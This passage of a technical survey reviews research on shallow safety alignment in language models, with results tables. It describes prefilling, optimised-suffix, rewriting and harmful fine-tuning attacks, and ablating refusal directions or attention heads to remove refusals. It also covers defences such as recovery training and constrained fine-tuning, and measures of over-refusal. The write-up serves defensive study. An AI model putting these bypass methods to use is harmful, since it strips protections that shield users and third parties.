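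Prefilling, which fixes the first words of the model's reply before the model continues, gives more direct evidence because it tests behaviour. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful reply, the attack success rate against the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

### Why later words learn little

Safety training mostly changes the first words of a reply partly because the example refusals people write don't start with half a harmful answer and then change course. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores replies that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

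Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that tokens the model already predicts well produce little training signal. Cross-entropy pushes up the logit of the correct next token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of only 0.02. If the base model can already complete a refusal from its first few words, training on the rest of the refusal changes the model little.

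They call this tendency to continue in the same vein autoregressive consistency, and state it as an assumption about the base model. For every ε above zero, there is a position t* in the reply such that, at all later positions t,

p_base(next token | request, reply so far) > 1 − ε

The assumption covers refusals and harmful replies alike. From it, the researchers prove that a small change in the model's parameters changes the next-token probabilities after t* at a rate of at most C·√(2ε), where C limits how fast the logits can respond. Each training step can weaken the model's confidence slightly, so the proof tracks how ε grows from step to step. The theorem applies to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After K steps, at every position later than t*,

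‖p_trained − p_base‖ ≤ δ, provided that η ≤ (√(ε + δ) − √ε) / (α·K·G)

Here δ is the largest change tolerated, η is the learning rate, G is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient, and α is a constant that depends on how smoothly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. In words, if training is gentle enough, the model's predictions late in a reply stay close to the base model's.

The condition on η limits how far training can move the model in total. Lyu and colleagues assume that such a small movement is enough to teach the refusal opening, but the theorem does not show this.

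Their measurements support the assumption only loosely. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty that the assumption requires. The researchers note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and they claim only that the results support a weaker version of the assumption.

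The softer version makes the theorem much weaker. When ε is 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, which imposes no limit because the quantity it is meant to bound is below 1 for any probability distribution. With the same ε and a tolerance δ of 0.01, the theorem permits about a fourteenth of the total movement it would permit if ε were zero. A token with a probability of 0.5 still receives half the push of a completely unexpected one, and a refusal can contain hundreds of tokens (one of Llama 2's had 325). The measurements are therefore consistent with a weaker signal at later positions, but they don't show that the signal is negligible. Training may also change the first words most because they are nearly the same in every training refusal and so push the model in the same direction each time.

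Another explanation comes from *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026), which proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions that decide whether a reply will be harmful, and vanishes after them. On this account, training would barely change later words even if they were hard to predict, because earlier words have already settled whether the reply is harmful. Bach and colleagues argue instead that gradients weaken with position, since later tokens depend on more context and influence fewer predictions. But distance alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because a few hundred suitable examples are enough to teach a model something new 50 or 100 tokens into a reply.

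### Guarding the first words during later fine-tuning

If safety depends on a few opening words, a developer can try to protect those words during later fine-tuning. They are vulnerable because harmful training examples open with words to which a safety-trained model assigns very low probability, which produces large gradients at those positions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. Ten steps on a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries also raised the rate to 22.1%, possibly because the summaries lacked the cheerful stock openings to which the chat model assigned high probability, which again produced large gradients at the start.

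Their remedy replaces the cross-entropy at each position t with

loss at position t = −(2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ)))

where yₜ is the token in the training example, π(yₜ) is its probability in the model being fine-tuned, π₀(yₜ) is its probability in the original aligned model, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the NPO unlearning loss with the sign inside σ reversed, so it raises the probability of the training example where NPO lowers it. Differentiating it gives the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight:

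wₜ = 2 / (1 + (π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ))^βₜ)

When fine-tuning starts, the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1 and the method behaves like ordinary fine-tuning. As the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, the weight shrinks, and βₜ controls how quickly.

| Rise in the token's probability | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
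| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Thousandfold | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

When β is very small, the loss is cross-entropy plus a constant. When β is very large, the loss penalises the model only if the token has become less probable than it was in the aligned model, so training doesn't push the probability above that level. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. These settings keep the opening close to the aligned model's and let later tokens adapt to the new task.

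| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples that teach absolute obedience | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger (trigger present) | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |

When the model was fine-tuned on GSM8K school mathematics, the constraint lowered its accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Varying β confirmed that the position matters. A uniform β of 0.1 left harmful fine-tuning almost as damaging as before, at 86.2%. A uniform β of 2 held that figure to 0.5% but also prevented the model from learning the mathematics, and accuracy fell to 2.1%.

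The table somewhat overstates the constraint's benefit, because the constrained runs also increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps and the ordinary runs did not. This warm-up matters because the weight starts at 1, so a few large early steps can break the alignment before the constraint takes hold. With the constraint but no warm-up, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 29.1% of the time and the obedience examples 69.6%. Warm-up alone did nothing against the harmful examples (89.4%). On the dialogue summaries, however, it accounted for the whole benefit, with 3.8% harmful replies for warm-up alone and 23.1% for the constraint alone.

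This kind of constraint protects a model only if whoever runs the training chooses to apply it. It suits a company that fine-tunes its own models on customers' data, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from training with the ordinary loss.

### Constraining particular words

The constraint also transferred poorly to newer models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retested it on models fine-tuned with 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones, and compared it with the paper's own method, PACT. PACT acts on output probabilities to protect particular words wherever they occur in the reply.

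The researchers chose the words by comparing an aligned model with its base version on refusals of harmful requests and picking the 50 tokens whose average probability had risen most. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "assistant" and a comma. Raising the logits of all 50 in Qwen2.5-7B cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens completely raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. These words are therefore enough to cause a refusal, but most attacks still failed without them, so the model depends on them less than the researchers claim.

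PACT adds an auxiliary objective to the usual loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + 3 · (KL divergence from the aligned model over the safety tokens)

The penalty gives more weight to tokens whose probability rose more during the original safety training. The aligned model that serves as the reference is itself shallowly aligned, so its probability of refusing falls once it has processed the beginning of a harmful answer in a training example. PACT therefore blends in a second set of predictions, which the reference model makes from the reply without the request. This second set gets more weight the more widely the fine-tuned model spreads its probability over the safety tokens, compared with the reference model's spread in that set.

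The table shows attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constraint on first tokens | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the first-token constraint also removed the benefit of fine-tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K was 56.6% before fine-tuning, 81.7% after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, and 56.0% with the constraint. PACT reached 80.9%.

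Restricting the penalty to safety tokens explains little of PACT's advantage. On a news classification task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave 73.0% attack success on HarmBench. Limiting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting those tokens gave 51.5%. Most of the gain came from adding predictions made without the request to the reference, which made it harder for harmful text to sway and lowered attack success to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues tested plain requests without prefilling, so their results address whether safety training survives but not how far into a reply it reaches.

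### Teaching a model to recover

Deeper alignment requires training on replies that have already gone wrong. Qi and colleagues start from the probability of a whole harmful reply h to a request x. It is a product:

π(h | x) = π(first token | x) · π(the rest | x, first token)

Training can bring the product to zero by setting the first factor to zero, even if the second remains at 1. The model then looks perfectly safe until someone supplies the first token. To close this gap, the probability of continuing must be low after any number k of harmful tokens. Their recovery training therefore pairs a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful reply with an ordinary refusal r:

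loss = α · average of [−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log π(y | z)]

The last term pairs harmless instructions z with the model's own original replies y to preserve its ordinary behaviour. In half of the harmful examples k was 0, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used only 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2.

Lyu and colleagues' account helps explain why so few examples can work. If a model gives a high probability to a harmful reply continuing, it gives a very low probability to a sudden refusal. Training on such a refusal therefore produces a large gradient where the refusal begins, however late in the reply that is.

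| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before recovery training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful replies, as intended.

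Prefilling is the attack that most resembles the training examples, and all the prefilled openings were within the 100 tokens covered in training. The optimised suffix is a harder test, in which an algorithm adjusts a string added to the request to make a compliant opening more likely. When the researchers optimised the suffix afresh against the recovery-trained model, the attack's success rate on HEx-PHI fell only by half.

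In a later test that seems more encouraging, Bach and colleagues found that recovery training cut the success of optimised suffixes against the same model from 51.0% to 1.6%. Much of the difference from Qi and colleagues' result probably comes from how each group summarised its runs. This attack often fails to find a working suffix, and Qi and colleagues averaged the three most successful of ten attempts. The 51.0% figure has a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so some of the attempts behind it must have failed almost entirely. For a developer worried about a persistent attacker, the most successful attempts are the relevant ones.

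Recovery training also gave some protection against later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with the ordinary loss, the recovery-trained model still gave harmful replies 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original.

Bach and colleagues tried a different way to extend safety training to later positions. They penalised the logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most over the aligned model in harmful replies, and trained the aligned model to imitate a version of itself whose differences from the base model were exaggerated by a fifth. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3-8B, with almost no change on general knowledge and reasoning tests. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%. Many of the penalised tokens were punctuation and formatting, so it is unclear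 what the model learned from the penalty.

### Refusing at any point in a harmful reply

Recovery training shows the model one switch from a harmful answer to a refusal per example. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024), from about the same time as Qi and colleagues' work, trains that switch at every position in the response. The paper first counts where refusals start. Across 800 harmful queries under six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct placed a refusal word within its first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. A model that must decide this early can use only the request, even when the harm becomes obvious only as it writes the answer.

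Their decoupled refusal training has two terms. One is almost the same as recovery training, with a refusal after a random length of harmful reply. The other asks for a refusal word after every token of the harmful reply:

loss = −log π(r | x, first k tokens of h) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, first t tokens of h)

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so training never rewards the model for predicting them. The researchers tested the terms separately on Llama 3 70B and judged the replies by hand.

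| Training | Request hidden in a coding task | Request rewritten by another model | Request framed as text to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Training on refusals after a harmful opening helped greatly against text completion but not against rewritten requests or coding tasks, where attack success was slightly higher than with ordinary refusals. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' results, in which recovery training worked best against attacks that control the opening. The harmful replies in the training data can't alone explain the gains from the second term, since DPO on the same replies did not improve the result on coding tasks.

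The method also made the model refuse more safe prompts, raising its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0%, but average attack success across the six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers measured over-refusal on the remaining XSTest prompts, which share their style and origin with the added ones, so it may have fallen less on other harmless requests.

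A model trained this way may learn a new surface cue and say "sorry" in response to alarming text anywhere in the reply. Yuan and colleagues tested one form of this risk by prefilling a reply that starts with an apology and then offers to comply anyway. The model stayed safe on every query. They describe this as a simulated adaptive attack, but they used a single fixed template and did not optimise it against the trained model.

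### When the harmful text comes later

All of these methods address replies that go wrong from the start. Lyu and colleagues object that a model tends to continue in the same vein as the preceding text at any point in a reply, so harmful text in the middle of a proper refusal may still make it comply. They tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and a passage of only ten tokens could be enough. Like prefilling, the attack requires control over the text of the reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

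This result also makes it harder to define deep alignment by token position. The model refused correctly for many tokens, which looks deep by that measure, but it still gave a harmful answer afterward.

Their defence trains on the worst such interruption they can find. For each harmful request, they insert the first 50 tokens of a harmful reply at 32 random points in a refusal. They then score each interrupted reply s by

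Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H is the average log-probability, per token, that the model gives to the rest of the harmful text. R is the same average for whichever of four short refusal openings the model finds most likely. A high score means that the model would much sooner continue the harmful text than refuse. Training uses only the interruption with the highest score, and minimises

loss = λ · [−log π(r | x, worst s)] + (1 − λ) · (cross-entropy on harmless instructions)

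with λ at 0.5. The choice of s changes as the model improves, which makes this a form of adversarial training. The table gives attack success against Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Further training | Inserted in a refusal, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Prefilled, 25 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
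| Recovery after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Recovery training partly protected models against insertions, even though it had never used them. Worst-case training, which did use insertions, protected against them far better and was about as good against prefilling. In Gemma-2-9B, however, it was worse against prefilling, and 100-token prefills succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after recovery training.

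Some features of the experiment make the numbers less certain. The recovery training always used 50 harmful tokens, while Qi and colleagues' version varied the length and included plain refusals, so theirs might have done better. Lyu and colleagues also did not train on randomly chosen insertions, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching for the worst one is worth the extra computation. They counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. This method has the same weaknesses as Xue and colleagues' phrase matching, and training on refusals teaches the model exactly the phrases on the list.

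The researchers used HarmBench's own evaluation procedure to test four common attacks that change the request itself. Worst-case training cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, and that of rewriting by another model from 7.5% to 1.0%. They compared the trained model only with the original chat model, so ordinary recovery training might account for part of the drop. They also did not report how often the trained model refused harmless requests, which is a serious omission because Yuan and colleagues found over-refusal with a similar objective.

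*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the safety decision to a single token that comes after a written assessment and before the reply. KL divergence between the trained and untrained models is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply, so the reply still resembles the untrained model's. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, though training had also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant. Anyone able to edit the model's output could attack the decision token in the same way as the first words of an ordinary refusal, but the model can now draw on a written assessment before deciding.

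## Do models represent harm more reliably than they act on it?

Training can make a model base its refusals on a request's intent instead of its wording only if the model's hidden states already carry information about intent, or if training can create it. Studies of open-weight models mostly agree that the hidden states carry this information, and that much of it remains when an attack gets the model to give a harmful answer. There is weaker evidence that the information tracks harm and not just the vocabulary of harmful requests.

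### The refusal direction

Most of these studies look for a direction in hidden-state space. Researchers run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average hidden state on harmful prompts − average hidden state on harmless prompts

They then scale the result to length 1. Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a token just after the user's request and called the result the refusal direction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting this direction from the hidden states stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

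The direction clearly affects behaviour, but its name is one interpretation of what it represents. The harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, or wording that harmful prompts share.

### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. A chat model receives each request in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

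Hidden states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Those for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests, and those for harmless requests that it refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. Hidden states at the end of the template grouped by whether the model answered or refused. A model could therefore represent a request's harmfulness correctly a few tokens before wrongly answering or refusing it.

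The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request. Adding this direction to the hidden states of harmless prompts, which is called steering, made the models refuse them. Steering along the refusal direction also causes refusals, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". With harmless prompts, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

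The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because simply pushing the model towards refusing wouldn't produce that word. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because "No" is itself a refusing word and the refusal direction could promote it whatever the model's judgement. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also separate recognition from refusal in *Knowing without Acting*, but they report that changing the recognition signal alters how a model understands a request without triggering a refusal. This conflicts with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who produced refusals by steering, so it is unsettled how directly recognition leads to refusal.

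Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests reversed their behaviour but barely changed the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B.

### What survives an attack

Different attacks suppress different signals. Chua and colleagues measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack, then computed a corresponding pair from the first 32 tokens of the reply.

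| Attack | Harm direction, prompt | Refusal direction, prompt | Both directions, reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Active | Suppressed | Active |
| Request rewritten by another model | Suppressed | Active | Active |
| Request hidden in a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weakly active |

The model still recognized the request as harmful only under the persona attack. With rewritten requests, the harm signal appeared once the model was writing the harmful answer, which suggests that a safety objective should also act on hidden states in the reply. Rewritten requests also drew harmful answers while the refusal direction was active, so high activation along that direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

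Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the surviving signal to particular attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and used the weights of earlier heads to work out how each could contribute to it. They then scored each head on harmless requests, on harmful requests the model refused, and on successful attacks built from those same harmful requests. Successful attacks were rare, so about 10,000 attempts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

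In Llama 3, 118 of the 416 heads examined distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Attacks left 80 of these largely unchanged, weakened 21, mostly in the earliest layers, and strengthened 17. To test whether the weakened heads matter, the researchers subtracted the refusal signal from heads' outputs while the model processed plain harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads raised attack success from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Doing it to about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%.

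The evidence on the strengthened heads is weaker. Suppressing them during an attack lowered average activation in later layers by 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2, but the researchers did not test whether the model's replies changed. They also measured everything along the refusal direction, so the surviving signal may not represent harm itself.

A further result suggests that the strengthened heads may be detecting the style of an attack, which is a surface cue. The strengthened and weakened heads behaved alike on the words of the original harmful request, but the wording that the attack added raised the strengthened heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and lowered the weakened heads' scores by about the same amount. Wrapping harmless requests in the same attack wording would help to test this interpretation.

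The broader set of signals is still useful for detecting harm. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses these signals without further training and tested it on ten datasets. They measured macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed harm and false alarms. For Gemma-2B, the model's own refusals scored 0.470 and the detector scored 0.853.

### From recognition to refusal

If harm and refusal are separate signals, an objective that strengthens recognition of harm will help only if recognition leads to refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this link in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, many of which people can interpret. The researchers found the features that most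 affected refusal in each of seven categories of harm, then labelled those common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. When the researchers held Llama's refusal features fixed, suppressing its harm features had little effect on refusals. At least in Llama, recognizing harm therefore seems to influence whether the model refuses mainly through the refusal features.

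They also took disguised harmful prompts that the models had answered and compared them with plain rewrites that the models refused. In Llama, the disguise lowered refusal features by 40% but harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, it lowered refusal features by 73% and harm features by 49%, so it also removed much of the model's recognition of harm. Strengthening the link between recognizing harm and refusing would probably help Llama more than Gemma with prompts like these.

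*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) looked for the same link between attention heads in six models. To find detection heads, the study compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "model" in a request to make something. It chose the heads whose attention moved most towards the harmful word. It chose as refusal heads those whose output during a reply pointed most strongly along a refusal direction.

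For each pair of prompts, the researchers then copied the detection heads' output on one prompt into the model's run on the other. In five models, copying from the neutral prompt into the harmful one closed 20% to 35% of the gap in refusal-head activity, and copying the other way closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%, so most of its recognition must reach the refusal heads by another route.

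The experiment shows that the detection heads influence refusal, but not that they detect harm. Each word swap changed both the vocabulary and the intent, so a head that responds to the word "bomb" in any context would also pass the test. Pairs that keep the alarming word and change only the intent would be a better test of harm detection.

Chu and colleagues doubled the output of detection and refusal heads, and in some models also strengthened certain neurons in the feed-forward layers. When they optimised new suffixes against the edited models, the share of safe replies rose in all six, for example from 30% to 70% in Qwen2.5-7B. But refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts also rose, by 6.5 to 16.7 points, in five of the six. Chu and colleagues describe the edit as sharpening the boundary between harmful and harmless meaning, but the extra refusals suggest that it also strengthened responses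 to wording or made the models more likely to refuse in general.

### The tokens that open the assistant's turn

The assistant header is the set of template tokens that comes just before a model's reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted this header again in the middle of a harmful reply. Many models then refused, even after hundreds of tokens of harmful text.

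To find out why, the researchers trained a linear probe on hidden states at the inserted header. They sampled conversations every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of the reply. The probe separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several families. Probes on the last ordinary token of the reply did worse. The benign and harmful conversations came from different datasets, so differences in style might explain some of this accuracy. However, the probe also worked on other harmful datasets and raised few false alarms on harmless tasks.

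Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, has two versions, neither of which changes the model's weights. One inserts the header at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and stops the main reply if that branch contains a refusal. The other stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

With a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets. A version with Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, and the probe version of Any-Depth Alignment nearly always stopped the reply. Asking the model whether its own reply was harmful worked 95% to 99% of the time. Hidden states at the original header, before any reply, were much harder to separate in the researchers' two-dimensional plots, but reducing the states to two dimensions can hide a boundary that exists in the full space.

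Relying on these tokens can also be a weakness. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that various aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered at the template tokens when making safety decisions, a problem they call template-anchored safety alignment. Their experiments link this overreliance to the success of attacks on the prompt. Yeo and colleagues likewise found that refusal features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt.

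These results make sense if the template tokens gather evidence of harm from the preceding text and pass it to the decision. They may do so because training has repeatedly placed refusals right after them. The evidence would then be easy to read at those few positions, but an attack that disrupts them could prevent a refusal without removing the evidence elsewhere. Inserting the header again gives the model another chance to decide, but still depends on the same tokens. Leong and colleagues tried detaching the safety mechanism from the template and report promising results against attacks.

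### What a new refusal attaches to

Refusal training starts from what the model learned in pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small two-layer transformers that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring from examples which one to copy. Some models saw equal amounts of both tasks throughout pretraining. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even split. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

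Models first trained equally on both tasks often refused the task they were supposed to keep performing, especially early in fine-tuning. Models first trained unevenly over-refused much less. Disabling attention in the second layer hurt performance on both tasks in the evenly trained models. In the unevenly trained models, it cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to about 2% but left accuracy on the other task at 99%, so the two tasks relied on partly separate components.

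Copying activations between prompts in the fine-tuned models showed that refusal relied on the components that had already been most important for the tasks. When the tasks shared a pathway, refusal used it too. The comparison has a selection problem because only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models learned both tasks well enough to be included, while all 100 of the other models were included.

By analogy, a language model that processes harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming through the same components might refuse both after safety training. The experiment doesn't show that refusal relies more on surface cues than on meaning, since neither copying task is a surface version of the other. The researchers also didn't test whether the order of pretraining has this effect in large models.

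### Does the model have to use the feature already?

A probe may read information that the model never uses. This objection applies to the header probe, because it reads hidden states that arise only when a header appears in the middle of a reply, which doesn't happen in ordinary generation. The objection applies less to the harmfulness direction and the detection heads, because changing those changed the model's answers or its internal refusal signal.

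A new training objective could help most, though, when the feature is present but doesn't yet affect refusals. It matters more whether the feature still tracks harm when the wording changes, and probe results can be misleading about that too. Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied it to disguised harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B had answered. The probe classed 97% of them as harmful, but this is weak evidence that the model still recognized the harm, because a random control classed 99% as harmful and the test had no harmless prompts to check whether the probe was giving everything the same label.

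### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues built a training objective around the two directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM-VA*, have a similar aim but edit the weights directly, bringing a model's willingness to answer into line with its judgement that a request is safe. In HARC, the added loss on a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − cos(h₁, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, v_refusal))

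where h₁ is the hidden state at the end of the request, h₂ is the hidden state at a template token after it, v_harm and v_refusal are the two directions, and m is the similarity that training aims for. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity. A matching pair of terms applies to the reply. The total loss also includes cross-entropy on refusals and a KL penalty that keeps replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

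The researchers describe this as coupling harm to refusal, but the loss only adds two separate terms. Training can satisfy each on its own, using any cue that the harmful training prompts share. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, and the results on Llama-3.1-8B are mostly good:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, rewritten requests | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
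| Attack success, persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, hidden in code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

The drop in false refusals is the best sign that the model relies less on alarming words. The KL penalty may account for part of the difference from ordinary refusal training, which used the same data without the penalty.

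Requests hidden in code still succeeded 29% of the time. Chua and colleagues attribute this to a lack of gradient when hidden states are almost perpendicular to both directions. That can't be right as stated, because for a hidden state of a given length, the gradient of the cosine is largest when the vectors are perpendicular. More likely, the training data contained few or no such requests. The researchers are still right that the method strengthens recognition the model already has rather than building it from scratch. They suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions.

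The method was not tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. In a separate test, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

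## What changes when a model must decide from its own account of the request?

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, usually starting by restating what the user wants. The restatement may leave out some of the role-play or fictional framing around a harmful request, so a model that based its safety decision on the restatement might be harder to mislead with wording. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed two auxiliary objectives to make reasoning models decide this way. They trained models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

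### The restatement and the key sentence

Zhou and colleagues call the request X and the model's restatement of it U. The next sentence is the key sentence, K, in which the model either voices concern or starts planning an answer. They read 30 replies to harmful requests from the original 8B model and 30 from its safety-trained version, all of which began with a restatement. In 86.7% of the original model's replies and all of the safety-trained model's, a key sentence indicated whether the whole reply would be safe. This shows that the key sentence predicts the outcome, but not that it causes it.

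Zhou and colleagues then collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on the safety-trained 8B model. They showed the same model each restatement without the request and asked whether the user's intent was safe. It answered correctly 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4o. They conclude that the model's restatement contained useful information about harm, but the model didn't use it when deciding how to reply.

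The 80.4% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. All 148 restatements came from harmful requests, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The fine-tuned model may have scored higher than GPT-4o only because it was quicker to call things unsafe. The question also drew the model's attention to safety, which nothing did while it was answering the original request.

### Two heads and a hidden request

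The training data came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful queries paired with safety reasoning and 915 harmless queries paired with helpful answers. GPT-4o marked where each restatement ended, and the researchers corrected the harder cases by hand.

One objective attaches two prediction heads to the model during training. Each is a single linear layer that predicts whether the query is harmful from an average of last-layer hidden states. The joint head averages over the request and the restatement, and the restatement head averages over the restatement alone:

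S₁ = H₁(average hidden state over X and U)

S₂ = H₂(average hidden state over U)

If y is the query's true label (0 or 1) and S is the probability a head gives to label 1, the loss is the usual cross-entropy for two classes:

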